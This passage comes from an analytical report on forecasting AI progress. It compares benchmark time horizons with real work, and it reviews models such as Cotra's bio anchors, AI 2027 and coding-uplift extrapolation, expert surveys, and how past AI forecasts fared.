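| 9 hours | already there | 20 months | 40 months |
| 40 hours | 9 months | 29 months | 58 months |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 17 months | 37 months | 74 months |

The delay is 20 months in every row of the third column, but in the last column it grows from 40 months to 49 and then 57. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how fast AI performance on real work is improving.

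The explanations for the gap have different implications for whether it is growing. A steady share of impossible requests produces a fixed delay, because it shortens the horizon by the same factor each year as long as the slope stays the same. Knowledge that newcomers lack could produce a delay that shrinks. Faster training on checkable tasks would make the gap grow. The evidence from real work doesn't yet show which effect is strongest. METR's code review found opposite results for different projects, RLI has no time horizon, and OpenAI's logs show a clear slowdown only at the success rate where the estimate is least certain.

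Naam's claim that the gap is widening rests on only four months of logs, which is very little evidence. The benchmark trend predicts just one doubling in that time, and changes in what staff delegate could hide or imitate much of it. If real work is doubling every eight months, the gap would grow from a factor of 33 to about 93 within a year, which should be visible even in noisy data. But OpenAI would have to keep its method unchanged for that year, and it updated the method between September and November.

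## How do forecasters build the gap into their models?

Nobody has settled how much benchmark time horizons overstate AI's ability to do real work, so forecasters who use them to predict when AI will reach a given capability have to assume a correction. They can assume that training for long tasks takes more resources, add months for each skill the benchmark leaves out, or require a longer horizon than the job seems to need. Some have begun to extrapolate AI's effect on programmers instead of benchmark horizons.

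### Making long work more expensive to train

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" put the correction into the cost of training transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She lowered the training figure over time to allow for better algorithms, and looked for the year when a company could pay for the training.

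The training estimate depends on task length. Epoch AI explains Cotra's "effective horizon length" as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to an AI system made it better or worse. The effect of a change shows at once when a model predicts the next word, but may take months to show when a model runs a company. For the same number of training samples, a horizon of an hour requires 3,600 times as much computation as a horizon of a second. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years and averaged the results with other estimates, such as one based on the computation done by all animal brains during evolution.

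Allowing for long tasks raised Cotra's 2020 estimate of the compute required more than 3,000-fold, but it moved the date by only a few years. Her median requirement was about 3 × 10³⁴ operations for medium horizons and 10³⁸ for long ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and at that pace a 3,000-fold increase takes a little over six years.

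Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks much too late because effective compute has grown faster than she assumed. It grew 10.7-fold a year, and most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. Her model requires effective compute to grow by roughly twelve powers of ten, which takes 22 years at her rate and less than 12 at the measured one. She had based the algorithm estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had written that she spent the least time on that part. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

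*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls for independent teams to challenge the core assumptions of models like Cotra's and check their predictions as results come in. Cotra's case supports this proposal, because critics argued at length about the anchors while the assumption that mattered most got much less attention.

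### A list of missing skills

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. Even its writers considered it fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to an 80th-percentile case and says that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028.

One of the methods behind the scenario, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, the day-long machine-learning problems that METR also uses. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to the best scores and estimated when AI would match strong human experts. They then listed what such a system would still lack before it counted as a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder. It would have to:

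- complete projects that take people far longer than a day
- work in large, complicated codebases
- manage without ready-made tests and feedback
- handle several projects that affect one another
- learn the specialised methods of a leading AI company
- do all this cheaply and quickly enough.

A final entry covered gaps that nobody had thought of.

Each forecaster guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the current pace. A simulation drew a duration for each gap, added the durations to the date RE-Bench saturates, and shortened the total time to allow for AI speeding up research. If RE-Bench saturates in January 2026 and six gaps take six months each, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2029. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average over that period, the coder arrives in January 2028 instead.

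Both the median of each estimate and its uncertainty affect the forecast. If a gap has a median of six months but could easily take a quarter or four times as long, and its distribution is lognormal, with the usual long tail, then its average length is nearly 11 months. Six such gaps take 65 months on average, compared with the 36 months found by adding their medians.

A reader who disagrees with the method can at least see which entry to change. But there is no data to determine how long most of the gaps will take to close, and the method adds up these times as if AI closed the gaps one after another. Training on large codebases could also teach a model to handle longer projects, in which case two entries partly count the same delay.

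A high benchmark score may also do little to change a forecast if forecasters already expect it. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold. Both groups said that scores above human level on RE-Bench would hardly change their estimates, because many of them already expected saturation by 2027. They were more interested in month-long, open-ended research projects. If AI did better than human researchers at those, the experts' median estimate would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' would be 18%.

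### titotal and the shrinking doublings

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the curves and parameters behind *AI 2027*. He mainly criticized the forecast's superexponential option, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, whatever the starting horizon.

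Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the scenario came out, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The table shows how long it would take to get from that horizon, and from one a thousand times shorter, to a work-month of 167 hours if the first doubling takes four months.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
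| 0.9 seconds | 77 months | 35 months |

On the superexponential curve, changing the estimate of today's horizon by a factor of a thousand moves the forecast date by only ten months. titotal concluded that the forecast came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve and little from METR's measurements. Several other curves also fit the past data but gave very different dates.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted that titotal had found real mistakes, and he corrected the model. He defended superexponential growth with the same infinite-horizon argument as Kwa and colleagues. That argument is a good reason to include a superexponential curve, but it doesn't show how quickly doubling times should shrink. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the time horizon would grow from 15 minutes to a work-month in 31 months. If each took 20% less, it would take 18 months.

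Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain errors he didn't know about. In August 2026 he wrote in the AI Futures Project's update that he was glad he had made this adjustment. The project's members had formed their views and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its chart, so the model was partly a way to explain a judgement they had already reached. Its faults therefore damage the forecast less, but it also gave the forecast less support than readers may have thought.

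The project replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo gave his new forecast as "around 2030".

### How long a horizon is enough?

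The new model drops the list of gaps and estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require. It originally based this estimate on a time horizon. The forecaster chooses an 80% horizon on METR's scale that would be enough, and adjusts that choice to account for the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. METR's tasks are tidier than a company's, so a forecaster who thinks programmers' work mostly comes in month-long projects should require a benchmark horizon much longer than a month.

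*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

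A plain exponential shows how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, and a work-year is about 2,000 hours. Getting from one hour to three work-years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace. Requiring only one work-year saves nine months, and the faster doubling time saves another 16. The remaining 44 months, counted from February 2026, end in October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier, so the rest of the model, including superexponential growth and help from AI itself, also brought the forecast forward substantially.

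The required horizon can also be compared with measured gaps. If AI needs to do a month of real work, and benchmarks overstate its horizon 33-fold, as Naam estimated from OpenAI's data, then it needs a benchmark horizon of about 5,500 hours, or 2.8 work-years. This is close to Kokotajlo's original figure. His new requirement of one year would match a 12-fold gap.

Others think the gap is smaller still. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only a half or a third of those on METR's suite, and reports no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. If the gap is a factor of three, a benchmark horizon of three work-months would be enough for a horizon of one work-month on real tasks. A factor of 33 would require about three and a half more doublings, which would take about 14 months if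 the horizon doubles every four months.

Redwood also estimates a large gap in the other direction. It now thinks 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are around 20 times as long as on METR's suite, whereas it had expected them to be about four times as long. A single correction from benchmarks to real work may therefore describe the gap poorly, because the horizon depends so much on which benchmark and which work the forecaster compares.

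An earlier post, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), treats the remaining gap as a separate delay. It forecasts that AI is unlikely to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and that full automation of AI research would take more time after that. This separates the horizon from the further requirements, but the second delay is again a guess.

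By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that this problem had a good solution. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and possibly no finite horizon did. Forecasters also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend was, and the model's dates depended heavily on the answer.

### From 2x to 20x

The project's preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Uplift describes real work, so it already reflects the effects of unclear requests, missing context and time spent checking results. A forecaster who extrapolates it doesn't need to correct for them separately.

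An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all, so the simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

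The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimates | Doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Automated coder requires 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The required uplift matters less than the required horizon did. The full model's median for required uplift was 32, and using that figure instead of 20 delays the forecast date by only four months. Current uplift matters much more, especially when it is small. The low figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second developer trial, which METR believes understated the benefit. The gain over 1 is five times as large at 1.2 as at 1.04, and the choice between them moves the date by about a year.

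The doubling time has weak support too. It comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later. Taken literally, these figures mean that uplift minus one doubled every two months. The project lengthened this estimate to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

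The project argued that staff may well exaggerate, but that the doubling time would still be right unless they exaggerated more each time. However, the first survey's figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second's is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from a change in who answered or in how the project averaged the answers.

The third anchor was the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster extended that relationship to the revenue an automated coder would bring in. Revenue is easy to observe and reflects what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. The project expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue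 had grown tenfold a year for several years.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement would be more impressive if three separate teams had produced the estimates, but the same person chose the parameters for each. He says he guessed them without working out what results they would give, but the project acknowledges that it could have been biased towards its existing views without noticing.

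### Why the dates moved to 2027

In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, the project moved its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder because the AI must replace researchers as well as programmers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

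The new forecast starts from an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's main figure was a 1.9-fold acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Lifland and colleagues then applied several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
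| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The first method extends the recent growth of research taste in a straight line. Davidson's model assumes that AI can keep improving AI software without more hardware, so a forecaster who doubts this can't use the model as support.

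The February date comes from filtering the full model's runs, which simulate many histories with different parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Fewer than 4% of runs reached that level, even with Kokotajlo's parameters. AI became useful to researchers unusually early in the runs they kept, so those runs also tend to reach the superhuman researcher early. When the filter also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predictions got slower.

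Filtering treats the 1.7 as known, although METR called AI's share of the acceleration substantially uncertain. Suppose METR would produce such an estimate 80% of the time if AI had sped progress up that much, and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A forecaster who started at 4% should then move to 25%, which is still far from certainty. Someone who started at 30% should move to 77%. The low probability the model gave this result could also mean that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in it but reached no strong conclusions.

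In the median of the filtered runs, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the project cited in August, support this for tasks with checkable answers, on which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But models did much worse at designing evaluations for METR and at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*. The 2027 forecast therefore depends partly on whether judgement about checkable research carries over to other research.

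Most of the methods also rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so they could all be wrong in the same way if that data contains an error or reflects an unusual year. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, AI's contribution was below 1.7 and all the filtered dates are too early.

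The blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot.

These dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Since August the project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier posts left this unclear and its members made different assumptions, so part of any change from the earlier dates may come from the new condition. If companies agreed to the industry-wide pause that Lifland and colleagues call for, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher, and that would not show the forecast was wrong. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that politics and economics will increasingly decide what happens with AI, and that the methods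 that worked for forecasting technical progress do worse on political and economic questions.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, gets a much later date. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI under the survey's definition, AI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could therefore replace all of a company's programmers and researchers and still not qualify because it fell short in one other profession.

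The members of a forecasting panel don't all correct for the gap in the same way. One member may expect benchmark gains to stop, while another expects them to continue but thinks AI will take decades to learn the hardest occupations. The panel's median forecast combines these views without showing how much each contributes.

Surveys are also sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference is reasonable, because a machine may be able to do a job long before an employer uses it. But even for a single definition, asking the question differently moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the result of a survey from the year before.

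Sarma and colleagues identify another weakness that every method shares. The field has no set of resolved AGI forecasts, so nobody can check how often a forecaster's 50% dates come true. They also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which leaves trend extrapolation with short records. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, and the researchers then checked and revised it. The review summarises existing work and adds no data, but its figures from the Grace survey show how much a forecast can depend on the question.

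### A correction after capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the delay comes after the point where capability forecasts end. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work, as separate processes. Electric motors are a standard example of slow diffusion. Factories gained little when owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt factories around many small ones.

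On this view, METR's chart could be accurate and its trend could continue for years while the economy changed slowly. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to test it, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and a better model shortens few of these steps.

The argument is strongest against forecasts that infer the date of mass unemployment or very fast growth directly from the date AI reaches some capability. It is weaker against forecasts of an automated coder, because AI companies adopt their own models quickly and need few outside approvals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect obstacles to progress in AI itself, since much of the knowledge needed for real work becomes available only when people use AI in practice. How much this would delay a superhuman AI researcher depends on whether AI research needs that kind of knowledge or mostly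 consists of experiments that a company can run on its own computers.

### Data, definitions and assumptions

Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters made their predictions at different times, with different evidence available. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months, according to a post that Zvi quotes. The milestone stayed the same, and the biggest reason for the change was METR's report. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its answers about half a year before that report came out.

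Definitions can matter even more. In the Grace survey, the forecasts for the two questions were 69 years apart. Forecasts from the same group also vary with the definition. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, but gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The August forecasts for the automated coder show the effect of assumptions most clearly. Lifland and colleagues all used the same model, milestone and condition, and had discussed the same evidence, but each chose their own parameters and then adjusted the result by judgement.

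| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are only five months apart and the medians about two years apart, but the late dates differ by 40 years. The forecasters agreed that the trend could continue to an automated coder very soon, but not on how likely something was to stop it. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland allowed for a shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

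The two groups answered different questions at different times, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 2027 and the panel's 2050 comes from each source. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out by asking its panel when it expects the automated coder. If the experts answered 2030, most of the disagreement would be about how long AI will take to get from automating coding to automating everything else, whereas an answer of 2045 would mean it was mostly about whether the trend in coding will last.

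## How have these forecasts turned out?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will replace researchers, but many narrower forecasts have reached their target dates. Some were about test scores, and others were about AI's effect on sales, jobs or the pace of research. It makes sense to grade these two kinds separately, because a forecaster can be right about scores and badly wrong about jobs.

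### MATH, MMLU and the olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One was MMLU, and another was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in video clips and classify images subtly altered to fool them.

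| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video clips | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.1% |

The MATH score was far above the range the forecasters had thought likely. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which AI had almost reached three years early. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

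Much of the miss was due to timing, though. Google published the top-scoring model, Minerva, in the last days of June 2022, and the best published score before that was 6.9%. If Google had waited another week, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Minerva was a large language model trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Google had it write out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts. A curve through earlier MATH scores couldn't have predicted the jump, because those scores had hardly moved.

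A larger group of forecasters made similar errors in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to predict AI performance on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and to predict when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the relevant fields had given them 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected an olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

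The same advances in language models caused all four misses, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. They still show that a good forecasting record on other subjects didn't help much here. Superforecasters did worse than the experts. They had earned their name mostly on questions about politics and economics, where expecting little change is often a good rule.

### Scores that came in lower than expected

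Forecasters who had seen those results may have overcorrected. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% at the end of the year, but it was 81%. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best model reached only 74.5%.

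Both predictions exceeded the highest score a system could legitimately get, which OpenAI's audit later implied was about 84%. Forecasters couldn't have known this in early 2025, when the best estimate of the share of bad tasks was much lower. But this limit doesn't explain why progress stalled ten points below it that summer. The survey's other forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly close.

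Todd's forecast for Claude Mythos Preview was also too high. In spring 2026, before METR had measured the model, he used its score on Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes in May, about half his prediction.

This matters for the dispute about real work because Naam's factor of 33 relies on the same kind of conversion from an index score to a horizon. If his figure of nearly nine hours for the benchmark is too high by as much as Todd's was, the factor falls to about 17. One model is weak evidence for this correction, but it is one of the few for which anyone has checked the conversion against a later measurement.

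### Horizons at the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. In May, with more than seven months left, METR's result for Mythos Preview was 18 minutes short of that.

The METR chart that Naam reproduced in November puts Mythos Preview at four hours, 29% longer than the May figure. METR's estimates often change this much when it revises its tasks or analysis. The panel's forecast was slightly above AI's measured level when judged by the May figure, but the November figure implies that Mythos Preview had already exceeded the forecast in the spring.

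Judging by later models, the forecast was probably too low on either scale. Faisal puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at a working week, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about four hours if the slope is 0.6 and about ten hours if it is 1. The panel's median was therefore too low by one to six months of progress at the recent pace. That error is small compared with the one on MATH, but the panel was forecasting over a much shorter period.

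In January, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week is at the upper end of that range, and it came almost four months before the end of the year.

By March, Cotra had given up on her earlier forecast. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it could be measured.

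The revised forecast of 100 hours by the end of December may turn out to be a little too high. Getting there from 40 hours in early September takes 1.3 doublings in four months, or one every three months. Faisal's 3.6-month doubling time would lead to about 85 hours. METR's estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 85 from 100, so it may never be clear whether the forecast was right.

METR also changed the test during the forecast period, adding the longer and more open-ended tasks that Newsroom America described. If open-ended work is harder for AI, the new suite makes Cotra's January forecast look more accurate than the old suite would have.

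She also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful, because a project that takes one person many months usually consists of parts that take a few weeks each. If agents can split such projects even fairly well, a forecast of a 1,000-hour horizon will be hard to score, since few tasks will really be that long.

### AI 2027 at 65% speed

To combine the dozens of predictions in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario. If something happens in six months in the scenario but takes twelve in reality, the pace is 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. By July, with more data, it looked closer to 75%, and they later gave a range of 70% to 90%.

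Stretching the scenario's calendar from April 2025 to match these grades would push back its main event, the "takeoff" from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places over the course of 2027.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

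Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so their own dates at the 65% pace moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before the later upgrades.

The grade depends on the averaging method. They grouped related predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought equal weighting was a worse measure and didn't use it, though it would have given them a higher grade. They also published the spreadsheet, which matters because they were grading their own work.

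Kokotajlo would have expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. His median date was already 2028 when the scenario came out, although 2027 was still his most likely single year, according to Astral Codex Ten. If an event expected in 30 months takes a year longer, progress has run at about 71% of the expected pace. The grades for 2025 are therefore close to what his median implied, and they are stronger evidence against the scenario than against his actual forecast.

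The average also combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 model that reached the milestones on the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of the pace in the project's original graph, which contained an error. Naam says the original scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Most of that factor comes from comparing a forecast on METR's scale with work inside companies, and he agrees that the forecasters had warned about this difference.

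Not all of the scenario's predictions about use were too early. It predicted that in mid-2025 AI companies would advertise personal assistants that could order a meal but struggled to find many users, while coding agents would quietly begin to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both predictions about right. These predictions are less precise than a benchmark score, so a friendly grader can more easily count them as correct.

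### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

In November 2026 the same forecasters, Lifland and colleagues, announced that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They were comparing only how much AI speeds up AI progress. They inferred from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

The two statements are compatible. In the 19 months since April 2025, AI had progressed at an average of 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which left it two to six months behind. That average includes benchmark scores, valuations and computing power. AI can be behind on those and still help researchers more than the scenario predicted.

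The reversal is still striking, because help with AI research was one of the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo had found to be behind the forecast in February. The measurements had changed as well as the models. The February judgement rested mostly on a lower estimate of how much AI had helped programmers in early 2025, while the November one starts from the growth of one company's index scores and METR's opinion about what caused it.

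Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the project's most aggressive, had given this outcome a probability below 4%. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group had made the model more cautious on this point in December 2025. If METR is right, the old scenario was closer on this question than the better-built model that replaced it.

Others, including METR's own team, were surprised too. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi also argues, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that people who changed their minds were mostly correcting for not having believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already told them. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The argument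 is fair about the direction of the change, but Anthropic's figure covered all causes together, and outsiders had reason to be wary of a company's claims about itself.

Unlike with the failed forecasts about MATH, outsiders cannot check the answer to this one, because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) cites one sceptic of an intelligence explosion who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of only 1.3. If AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, which is inside the range that Greenblatt had predicted. The 4% forecast failed against METR's central estimate, but it may do better against the true acceleration.

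Some of the newest forecasts will be even harder to score. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because "a reasonable chance" could mean 10%.

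### Radiologists and driverless cars

The best-known failed forecasts are about real work. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and ten years have now passed.

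American hospitals are short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Hinton told *The New York Times* the same year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

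He had made two predictions, one about capability and one about employment. The first was partly right, since programs have matched radiologists on many tests of reading scans, though they often did worse on images from a hospital whose data they had not trained on. The second would have failed even if the first had been entirely right. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work instantly, each radiologist could handle 1.6 times as many patients. Doctors might then order more scans, as they did when digital images made reading faster, and hospitals could need as many radiologists as before.

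Driverless car technology itself came later than forecast. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. He expected new software to convert cars that Tesla had already sold, so a shortage of vehicles can't explain the delay. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, the leader in the United States, had about 2,500 driverless cars by late 2025 and was selling several hundred thousand rides a week.

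A demonstration drive is weak evidence of how close a car is to that standard. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. If a car can go 1,000 miles between serious mistakes, it must improve 500-fold, or about nine doublings, to match them. That would take three years at one doubling every four months, but 15 years at the 0.6 doublings a year that METR found for self-driving. Musk was also selling cars, so his dates are poor evidence of what disinterested forecasters would have predicted.

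### How much of the pattern is selection?

These cases suggest that people underestimate how fast AI will master tests and overestimate how fast it will change work. Some of that pattern arises because people remember certain forecasts and forget others.

Hinton's remark is famous because it failed. More importantly, until an event occurs, the only forecasts of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Someone who said in 2016 that radiologists would be replaced in 2060 won't be proved wrong for decades, unless it happens sooner. All the failed forecasts so far would be too early even if half of all forecasters had picked dates that were too late.

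Lists of benchmarks that AI has passed have the opposite bias, because they leave out tests on which progress was slower than expected, such as Steinhardt's altered images. Karnofsky (2025) uses such a list in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* to argue to policymakers that AI no longer has stable limitations. He points out that AI has caught up with people on long-standing tests of recognising images, transcribing speech and understanding language, and that it has passed newer tests much faster than expected. He adds that practical uses grew at the same time, so the scores can't be just an artifact.

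The fairest evidence comes from questions fixed before the answers were known. Forecasts of test scores were far too low in 2021 and 2022, mixed in 2025, and somewhat low so far in 2026. A straight-line extrapolation of Epoch AI's index from 2024 was also only slightly too low. The early misses don't justify assuming that every benchmark forecast will be too low.

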